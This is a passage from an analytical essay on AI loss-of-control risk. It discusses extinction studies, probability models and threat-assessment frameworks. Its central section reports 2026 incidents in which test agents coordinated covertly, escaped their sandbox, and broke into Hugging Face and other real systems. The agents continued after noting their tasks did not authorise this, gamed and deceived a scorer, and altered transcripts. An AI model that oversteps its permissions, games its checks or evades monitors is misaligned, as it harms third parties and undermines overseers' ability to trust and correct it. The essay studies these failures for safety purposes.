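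Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders will have capable AI too, and that a society with strong safeguards can survive some failures. They want governments to build that resilience rather than try to keep AI in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that organisations are slow to adopt AI where safety is at stake, but argues that their essay understates how much the technology could change human life.

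Their distinction between capability and power is correct. A high test score doesn't give a system power, and people can withhold power from a capable system. Whether they will depends on companies and governments, and the freight firms suggest that a good method won't be enough if companies lose customers by using it.

### Three routes to extinction

The strict degree asks far more of an AI system than the others. In 2025 a team of three at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

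The team examined whether nuclear war, disease or climate change could cause human extinction, and concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are numerous and widely spread. Disease was a more plausible route to extinction, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, though secret industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases might make the Earth uninhabitable.

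Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult, but not impossible. He says an AI system could succeed only if it aimed to cause extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, could win human help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep running without human support.

This is good evidence that a clever system could not easily wipe out humanity, but not that an escaped system would be safe. A nuclear war with survivors would still be the worst disaster in history. According to The Sociable, which covers technology, the RAND report says that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. The team also considered only three threats, all already well known.

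Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) that a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm anyone. They seem to disagree with Vermeer about the need for an objective, but the two positions are closer than they look. A badly chosen goal could be enough to cause a terrible disaster, but in most of RAND's scenarios somebody or something would still have to pursue the last survivors on purpose.

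Sienicki and Sienicki treat a catastrophe as a series of barriers that fail. An initial failure has to affect the real world, spread widely and continue despite attempts to stop it. Extinction also requires every means of survival to fail. They want separate evidence for each step, because proving that AI could cause serious disruption doesn't prove that nobody could recover from it. They add that people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden disaster, by handing over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back.

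They also describe a gap between capability and control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time *t* that would have serious consequences, and C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, G rises.

A rising G isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose the water behind a 10-metre dam is 4 metres deep, so that G, the water's height minus the dam's, is −6. If the water rises to 6 metres while engineers raise the dam to 11, G increases to −5, but the valley stays dry. If the water stays at 11 metres and the dam at 10, the valley floods even though G is constant at 1. Engineers can measure both heights in metres, but Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit. Their formula can't predict a disaster, but it is a useful reminder that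 the danger from a more capable model also depends on how well it is controlled.

### Carlsmith's six numbers

In 2021, Carlsmith published an estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, based on a similar series of steps. He gave each premise a probability of being true if the earlier ones are. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, so the original numbers are most useful as an illustration of how such an argument works.

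| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than faulty but attractive ones | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some faulty systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 7.9% |
| The problem grows until humanity loses its power | 40% | 12.8% |
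| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1 per cent. The right-hand column shows that the total would rise most if one of the least likely premises were certain. If it were certain that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe, the total would rise only to about 5.4 per cent.

Most of the dispute about what an escaped system could do concerns the fifth premise. A reader who expects people to withhold power from AI, or to take it back in time, might lower its probability from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, which would reduce the total to 0.6 per cent. A reader who expects competition to push people into handing over power might raise it to 80 per cent, which would double the total to 10.3 per cent. Raising each of the first five original figures by only 10 percentage points would bring the total to 12 per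 cent.

Critics of this method say that multiplying the probabilities of many conditions understates the risk when the conditions tend to occur together. A more capable system may be better at finding money, hiding and persuading people, and its owners may trust it with more access. Redwood's argument about autonomy depends on such increases in ability and access.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster requires five conditions, and considers it equally likely that AI will be hard or easy to contain. If it is hard, each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and if it is easy, each has a 20 per cent chance. The chance that all five hold is then 33 per cent if AI is hard to contain and almost nothing if it is easy, which averages to 16 per cent. If she instead averaged the chances for each condition first, she would get 50 per cent for each, and multiplying the five together would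 give about 3 per cent, roughly a fifth of the correct figure.

She multiplied the wrong figures. If the first condition holds, she has some evidence that AI is hard to contain, so she should think the second more likely. The correct figures for the five conditions are 50, 68, 76, 79 and 80 per cent, and their product is 16 per cent. Carlsmith asked for probabilities of this kind, so his method is mathematically sound. It is difficult, though, to honestly imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened and then judge how likely the fifth would be.

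People who defend multiplying the probabilities can point out that meeting one condition may also make others less likely. If a system seized control of a port, governments might restrict every similar system, which would make the later steps harder. Writing the steps out also helps people resist a vivid story in which each event seems to follow naturally from the last. But the number of steps is partly the author's choice. An argument split into ten steps, each 90 per cent likely, gives an overall probability of about 35 per cent, and an author who wants a lower number can usually add another step.

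Sienicki and Sienicki raise a different objection, that no single product of factors can cover every route to disaster. A person could do great harm with a system that has very little autonomy, so a formula that multiplied everything by a low figure for autonomy would wrongly put the risk of misuse near zero. Carlsmith's total covers only systems that seek power themselves. Estimating the whole risk from AI requires adding the risk from other routes without counting the same disaster twice.

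### Existing systems

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control", a term they define to include both the bounded and the strict degrees. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. To do serious harm, an escaped system would have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, and researchers had seen only simple versions of those abilities in laboratories.

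Bengio and colleagues were less sure about the future, citing some experts who consider loss of control implausible and others who think it could end in human extinction. They also warned that models had become better at recognising tests, which makes it harder to find out what the models can do.

Part of that judgement is already out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI has since seen Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceed an even faster trend on cybersecurity tasks, and Astra take over a well-protected simulated network. Such models are much less likely to lose track halfway through a long attack, and more likely to gain access that nobody gave them.

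These results are much weaker evidence about the other requirements. AISI's replication scores date from the summer of 2025, before Mythos or Astra existed, and a system that can break into a network still doesn't have an identity card or a chemical plant. Still, in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a real company, so the evidence about access no longer comes only from laboratories.

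## What did the escapes of AI agents in 2026 show?

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped from a test and got into someone else's computers. These incidents differed more than headlines might suggest in what the agents could do, what their developers had permitted, what the agents were trying to achieve, and what harm followed.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

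On 7 July OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received software and a description of one flaw in it, and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

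About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings come from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

Nobody who has seen the records disputes that the agents were skilled. They found software flaws that the makers didn't know about. According to OpenAI's technical report, it took them under 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access in several parts. Working together, they also did things that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed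 parts of the work on to others.

But the agents were poorly organised. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none answered.

The agents also misunderstood how the test was scored. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They avoided relying on this method because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Submitting the generated flags would have earned full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores. A system can therefore be capable enough to break into a company and still do so because of a mistaken belief.

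### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

The agents could do much more than they were permitted to do. They had permission to attack one program through one flaw, and they were told that any other approach would fail. Nobody had authorised them to go online, contact each other or access Hugging Face. But they could all reach a shared service for installing software, and they used it to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet.

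OpenAI had also removed several safeguards. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It had not given the agents the standing instructions that its commercial products use, and it had not turned on the monitors that read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to bad behaviour.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not test the safeguards, but they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

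These findings make it plausible that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with tools it already had. However, OpenAI produced the figures itself after the attack, and it describes the experiments with instructions as preliminary in its technical report. It had also improved its monitoring by studying the behaviour it now knew to look for, so the results are better evidence that the monitoring would have caught this attack than that it would catch a different one.

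Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when agents share what they find. By a crude calculation, it would have cut 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent found the passwords that let the others start. But with so few attackers, there might have been no message board for sharing the passwords.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to join in. Bouke's calculation about repeated attempts predicts this for an agent that has many chances to overstep and rarely stops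 safely.

The agents could have reported that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests that they cheated instead because training had sometimes unintentionally rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

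People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Agents first left notes for each other during training in May, and one team noticed some of the notes late that month. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the same software service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing three days later, before the leaders of its response understood what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

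OpenAI had an off switch throughout but did not know it needed to use it, which is the difficulty Wiener described in 1960. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

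### What the agents were after

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly after information about the scorer of their test. Many news reports said they were trying to steal the answers, but they already had the answers, so by Ward and colleagues' criterion for intent, that can't have been their aim. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

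Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining passwords or shared computer systems generally | 66 |
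| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or earlier records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but the agents' behaviour supports the general finding, since they had spent most of the two days before the attack working on ways to fool the scorer.

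The 66 agents that wanted passwords or computer systems in general are some evidence for instrumental convergence. Self-preservation is also on Bostrom's list, but here the evidence counts against convergence. Several agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, so that the others could learn from the result. One reasoned that it had little chance of success left and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This makes sense if the agents were pursuing scores, since an agent that can't score gains nothing by continuing to run.

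The agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged the same limit but decided to go on, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When the attack began, 533 agents were already using the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. These agents still had their instructions and discussed them at length, unlike the models in the *Missing Boundary* experiment, most of which overstepped after losing theirs.

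To support the claim that the agents recognised the limits, their written reasoning only has to show that the relevant information was available to them, and it does. It is weaker evidence of why they continued, because a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its actions. "Peers doing it" may have been a cause, or it may only be the kind of thing that people write before they do something they shouldn't.

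Some agents acted on their objections. OpenAI quotes one that read about the attack and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another continued to use stolen passwords but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another blocked the email because it would manipulate a real person. Such restraint was rare, though. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did.

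The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small, successful alterations. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people. This is reassuring about the agents' aims but not about their abilities, because the investigators later had to rely on the same transcripts the agents had altered.

### How much damage they did

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset. The agents also misused an account at one outside company and a customer's application at another. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

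Neither report estimates what the attack cost, but nothing they describe comes near $1.4 billion, where Stix and colleagues place the start of "bounded" loss of control. Hugging Face also shut the agents out on 13 July. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the attack was a serious deviation. It was certainly not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' stricter sense.

But the attack also lost its leaders by chance. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a larger and better-organised group for another day.

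Agents kept getting into OpenAI's own research systems after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of its computers. OpenAI then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and start rebuilding the affected systems. It could do this because it owned the computers and the agents were not trying to resist removal.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later found covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They pointed out the gap, and OpenAI invited them back to study about 1,300 transcripts that covered a little over 90 per cent. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

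OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from cuts marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A reader can reasonably trust the reported facts and still suspect that the tone is gentler than it might have been.

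A more serious weakness of the analysis is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators relied on it because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they can't rule that out.

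The counts of motives are therefore rougher than they look. The evidence for the break-in is stronger, because Hugging Face had detected it independently. By the time the two companies compared findings, Hugging Face had replaced two of the passwords that OpenAI found among its agents' files.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not include how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. So the investigators did not establish what the agents would have done if, for example, fooling the scorer had required destroying Hugging Face's data. One agent refused to delete machines, which is a hopeful sign, but from only one agent. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which makes it harder for outsiders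 to judge how clear the limits were.

### The wrong address

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found the breaches in six. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.

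These breaches took less skill. Willison (2026) called them similar to OpenAI's but "less impressive", and Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* says the models used fairly conventional methods, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw. The permissions were different too. Anthropic had told its models to attack the targets in a simulated exercise, and had told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because the test environment, which an outside partner supplied, was misconfigured. The models reportedly took the real systems for part of the exercise.

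In the 2026 escapes, Anthropic's models seem to have acted more like a demolition crew that knocks down a stranger's house because its worksheet has the wrong address, and OpenAI's more like a crew that knows the house isn't on its list but knocks it down because it needs the bricks. The owners suffer the same loss in both cases, but a correct worksheet would have stopped only the first crew.

The belief that a target is simulated excuses a model only until there is evidence that the target is real. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once there was such evidence. Their mistaken belief explains why they began the attacks, but not why they then differed. These breaches are also real cases of the danger that Astra's simulated attacks raised.

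Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and notified the affected organisations four days later, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. But the earliest breach was in April. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. A breach goes uncounted if neither the developer nor the victim notices it, so the known incidents are probably not the only ones.

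Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is a poor measure of the models' propensity to break into real companies, because a model can't do so in a run that offers no route to one. In 122 test runs on the live internet, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, or about 8 per cent of runs. That rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but much of the gap probably reflects differences in opportunity and definitions, since an unsanctioned action can be far less serious than a breach.

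The 19 actions were also concentrated in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, they would have fallen in about 18. An agent that oversteps once may be more likely to do it again, although a single episode can also be counted as several actions.

Google and Meta also had breaches in 2026, and Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. The problem is therefore unlikely to come only from something specific to OpenAI's training.

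### A warning, a leak or an exaggeration?

Cotra regards the Hugging Face attack as a major warning. She thinks it is more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes.

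Infosecurity Magazine attributes the escapes to a failure of containment. It argues that both companies' models pursued the objectives they had been given, without developing malicious intent, and that the environments around them were less reliable than expected. It concludes that organisations should apply least privilege to agents, as they already do to employees and ordinary software. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* also blames missing safeguards and sees no sign that rogue agents are about to take over.

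*The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an opinion article in the Indian Express by a scholar of AI policy at IIT Bombay, calls OpenAI's agents "pseudo-autonomous bits of code". It argues that describing the story with words such as "agent", "message board" and "message" makes them seem like people, which exaggerates what the technology can do and helps the industry sell it.

One can test the objection to the vocabulary by retelling the story without the disputed words. About 1,200 runs of two computer programs wrote more than 70,000 pieces of text and files to a shared service. Other runs read them and changed what they did next. Some 700 runs then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which none of them had permission to access. Hugging Face still has to replace its passwords in this version, so the capability doesn't depend on the disputed words. The attack is also hard to explain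 as marketing, because the victim announced it before the seller knew about it.

The critic is right, however, about some of the more colourful language. An agent writing "OH MY GOD!" when it finds the message board doesn't show that it felt anything. The number 700 can also be misleading. Seven hundred employees who joined a burglary would have made 700 separate decisions, and it would be astonishing if so few refused. But about 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of one model in similar situations, reading each other's messages, so their near-unanimity is evidence of one strong tendency repeated many times.

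Containment failed, and the 100-fold difference that OpenAI measured suggests that an agent's surroundings matter a great deal. But the agents at Hugging Face did not merely pursue the objective they had been given. OpenAI had asked them to break one program through one flaw. They instead sought a passing score by means that their instructions excluded, and wrote that they were doing so. Surroundings also can't fully explain why a few agents read the same message board and went no further. Infosecurity Magazine's account fits Anthropic's breaches better, at least until the models had evidence that their targets were real.

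Its practical advice is still sound, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't attack Hugging Face, whatever it is trying to do. But everyone who runs a capable agent has to follow that advice. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar ability soon, and whoever runs those models can leave the safeguards off.

Cotra's reading gets the most support from the agents' behaviour. They cooperated for days, kept going after recognising the limits, and learned to alter records that people also use. Her estimate of "more than half of the way" to a takeover is much harder to assess, since nobody has a unit for measuring that distance. The agents also showed little interest in hiding from people and no general wish to survive, while the covert operation inside a company that she forecasts would need agents that cared at least about hiding. She could reply that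 the skill is the hard part and that a different goal would be enough to redirect it. The incident neither confirms nor refutes that.

Experiments on the research model could help settle the matter. Researchers could give it solvable tasks, or a clear way to report broken ones, and see whether the attacks stop. They could also put it in a simulated network where deceiving the staff would help it, and count how often it tried. But Wijk and colleagues had no access to the model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

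## How should a threat be judged when capability is known and intent is not?

Nobody can now test what the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would have done with a different goal. Governments have a similar problem with foreign armies, which they can photograph without learning what the generals plan to do.

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published a formula for how governments deal with that problem:

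Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Intelligence agencies already judged threats by capability and intent. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, finds both factors in British assessments from as early as 1928 and in Britain's National Security Strategy of 2009. He claims that the formula has shaped what analysts look for, but not that they put numbers into it.

Singer multiplied capability by intent, so the threat is zero if either one is zero. France could destroy London with its nuclear missiles, but Londoners don't worry about it because they put French intent at about zero. A lone fanatic with no weapons has plenty of intent but is just as little threat. Greenhough notes in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted to reduce capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations. The Cold War threat eventually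 faded because the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent.

The formula uses estimates of capability and intent, so it describes the threat an observer perceives. If a country hides its missiles, its neighbours feel safer but are in just as much danger. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gives its developers the same false reassurance.

Planners often rely more on capability because it is easier to see and slower to change. An air force takes years to build and shows up in photographs, whereas a leader can change his mind overnight. Military intelligence turned this into a doctrine of "enemy capabilities", meaning the courses of action open to an enemy. The CIA borrowed the doctrine, as its *Notes in National Intelligence* describes. Analysts can more easily disagree about intent. Around 1950, according to research that Vandepeer cites, American and British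 analysts agreed about what the Soviet Union could do but not about what it wanted. The Americans inferred its intentions from communist ideology, while the British looked at several factors, above all its actions.

People's judgments of intent also depend on what they can easily observe. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, uses more than 30,000 documents to study how Britain assessed Nazi Germany and how two American administrations assessed the Soviet Union. She found that intelligence agencies tended to infer intentions from weapons, which they spent much of their time counting, while political leaders gave more weight to vivid information such as their impressions of the other side's leaders. People debating AI face similar temptations, because benchmark scores are plentiful and a single alarming transcript is easier to remember than a table of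 rates.

### The missile gap and the 1973 war

The United States badly overestimated Soviet missile capability in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched the first two satellites. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to a later American estimate, which judged that the missile tests had "an extremely high priority". Politicians then compared expected Soviet missiles with planned American ones. CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* says that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, and that the agencies didn't correct them until 1961.

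Better information from spies, intercepted communications and photographs ended the controversy. The revised estimate of September 1961, published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), explained that the Soviet force was small mainly because the Soviet Union had probably decided to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a smaller model. The earlier forecasts of Soviet capability had therefore depended on a guess about intent, since they had to assume how many missiles the Soviet leaders would choose to build.

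Israel made the opposite mistake in 1973. Its intelligence service saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering near the borders, but its senior analysts were convinced that Egypt wouldn't go to war before it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. They dismissed the Egyptian build-up as an exercise, and both countries attacked on 6 October.

The Israeli analysts were right that Egypt couldn't defeat Israel outright. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted a limited war to break a diplomatic deadlock, which only required his army to cross the Suez Canal and hold some ground. The analysts had measured Egypt's capability against the wrong goal. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking only whether a model can take over the world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a test's scorer, which required far less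 capability.

### One formula and many copies

Singer's formula treats intent as a single quantity, but one sentence of instructions can change an AI system's propensity. In AISI's early simulations, GPT-6 Astra's rate of unrequested attacks was 12 per cent when its instructions didn't mention using the internet and 0.4 per cent when they clearly ruled it out. Suppose that a company's instructions clearly rule out internet use in 95 per cent of its jobs and don't mention it in the other 5 per cent, and that the same rates apply. The overall rate is then about 1 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of the attacks come from the jobs whose instructions don't mention the internet. The overall rate alone doesn't show that the company's easiest remedy is to rewrite those instructions.

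Copies of a model can also all act the same way at once. If 1,000 human clerks each have a 1 per cent chance of stealing in a given year, and they decide independently, about ten will steal in a typical year. If 1,000 copies of a model would all steal in response to the same trigger, and that trigger has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a year, the expected number of thefts is still ten a year, but in most years there are none, and about once a century there are 1,000. The copies could therefore ruin a bank that can survive ten thefts in a year but not 500, while the clerks would only be a nuisance to it.

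Retraining can change a model's propensities within weeks, and a new tool can extend its capabilities in an afternoon. An estimate of either may therefore be out of date before anyone has finished checking it. By contrast, Australia could expect years of warning if Indonesia's intentions or capabilities changed, according to a 1971 Australian defence paper that Vandepeer quotes.

However, developers have two advantages over intelligence services. They can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, whereas nobody could rerun October 1973 to see how often Sadat would attack. They can also try to change what the model is inclined to do. But repetition helps only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised doesn't reliably show good intent, because a badly motivated model could behave just as well.

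Vandepeer thinks the formula is too simple even for human enemies outside governments. The men who bombed London's transport system in 2005 used home-made explosives, so there was no arsenal to count. Other writers have added opportunity and vulnerability to the formula. Both are important for AI, because the damage a model can do depends partly on what it has access to and how weak its target is.

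### An expected loss between 0.1 and 10

Suppose an AI system could do 100 units of harm each time it does a certain job, and testers know only that it would do so in between 0.1 and 10 per cent of jobs. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by its probability, so it lies between 0.1 and 10 units per job. Suppose also that a precaution, such as having an engineer watch the system, would prevent the harm and cost 3 units per job. The precaution is worthwhile if the system would do the harm in more than 3 per cent of jobs, and the testers don't know whether it would.

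The table shows how different discoveries would affect the decision.

| What the testers learn | Expected loss per job | Is the precaution worth 3 units? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.1 to 10 | Unclear |
| The harm would be 80 to 120 units | 0.08 to 12 | Unclear |
| The harm would be 20 units at most | 2 at most | No |
| The propensity is 0.1 to 1 per cent | 0.1 to 1 | No |
| The propensity is 5 to 10 per cent | 5 to 10 | Yes |

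A capability test settles whether a system is dangerous only if it shows that the system is too weak to do much harm. Once testers know that the system can do about 100 units of harm, a more exact figure hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how likely the system is to do harm. A company may still prefer to run another capability test, because a benchmark is easier to build than a realistic situation that tempts the system to do harm.

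Using a best guess doesn't avoid the problem, because there is more than one reasonable way to describe ignorance. Someone who considers every value between 0.1 and 10 per cent equally likely will get an average propensity of about 5 per cent and will take the precaution. Someone who spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 0.1 and 1 per cent is as likely as one between 1 and 10, will get an average of about 2.1 per cent and won't take it.

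A fairly small number of tests could show roughly how likely a system is to cause an incident. A system with a 3 per cent chance of causing one in each run would get through 100 runs without an incident only about 5 per cent of the time, so 100 clean runs are good evidence that the chance is lower. Equally good evidence that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 clean runs. These figures assume that the test resembles the real job and that the system doesn't behave better because it is being watched.

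### Motive, capability and evasion

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend Singer's idea to AI by multiplying three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They scored 13 models on each factor and counted how often, in 400 simulated cases, each model completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing. The correlation between a model's combined score and its average failure rate was 0.84, so the scores account for about 70 per cent of the variation in failure rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to differences in evasion.

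This finding supports the view that capability alone is a poor guide to danger. However, the researchers built each simulated case from the same kinds of behaviour they had used to calculate the scores. The correlation therefore shows that short tests can predict the results of longer ones, but nobody yet knows whether they predict real incidents.

Multiplying the factors also creates a problem if a model that is good at evading monitors hides its motives from testers. Suppose a model's true scores are 0.4 for motive, 0.5 for capability and 0.2 for evasion, which gives a product of 0.04. A later version has the same true motive and capability scores but scores 0.6 for evasion, so its true product is 0.12. If it hides its motive well enough to score only 0.1 on that test, its measured product is 0.03, a quarter lower than the earlier version's 0.04, even though it is three times as dangerous.

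### Seven signs and six levels

Intelligence agencies also watch for preparations. Their analysts decide in advance what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving fuel forward or cancelling soldiers' leave, and then look for those signs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They list seven signs:

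- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported in February 2026 that all seven signs had already appeared in experiments or in ordinary use. They grade the overall situation from level 0, where there are no signs, to level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures don't work. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 4 involves measurable harm, widespread incidents in ordinary use, and several signs occurring together.

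The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed a real company and showed several of the signs together, which suggests level 4. The scale is based on the assumption that serious harm will come from products in use, but OpenAI's test had fewer safeguards than its products do.

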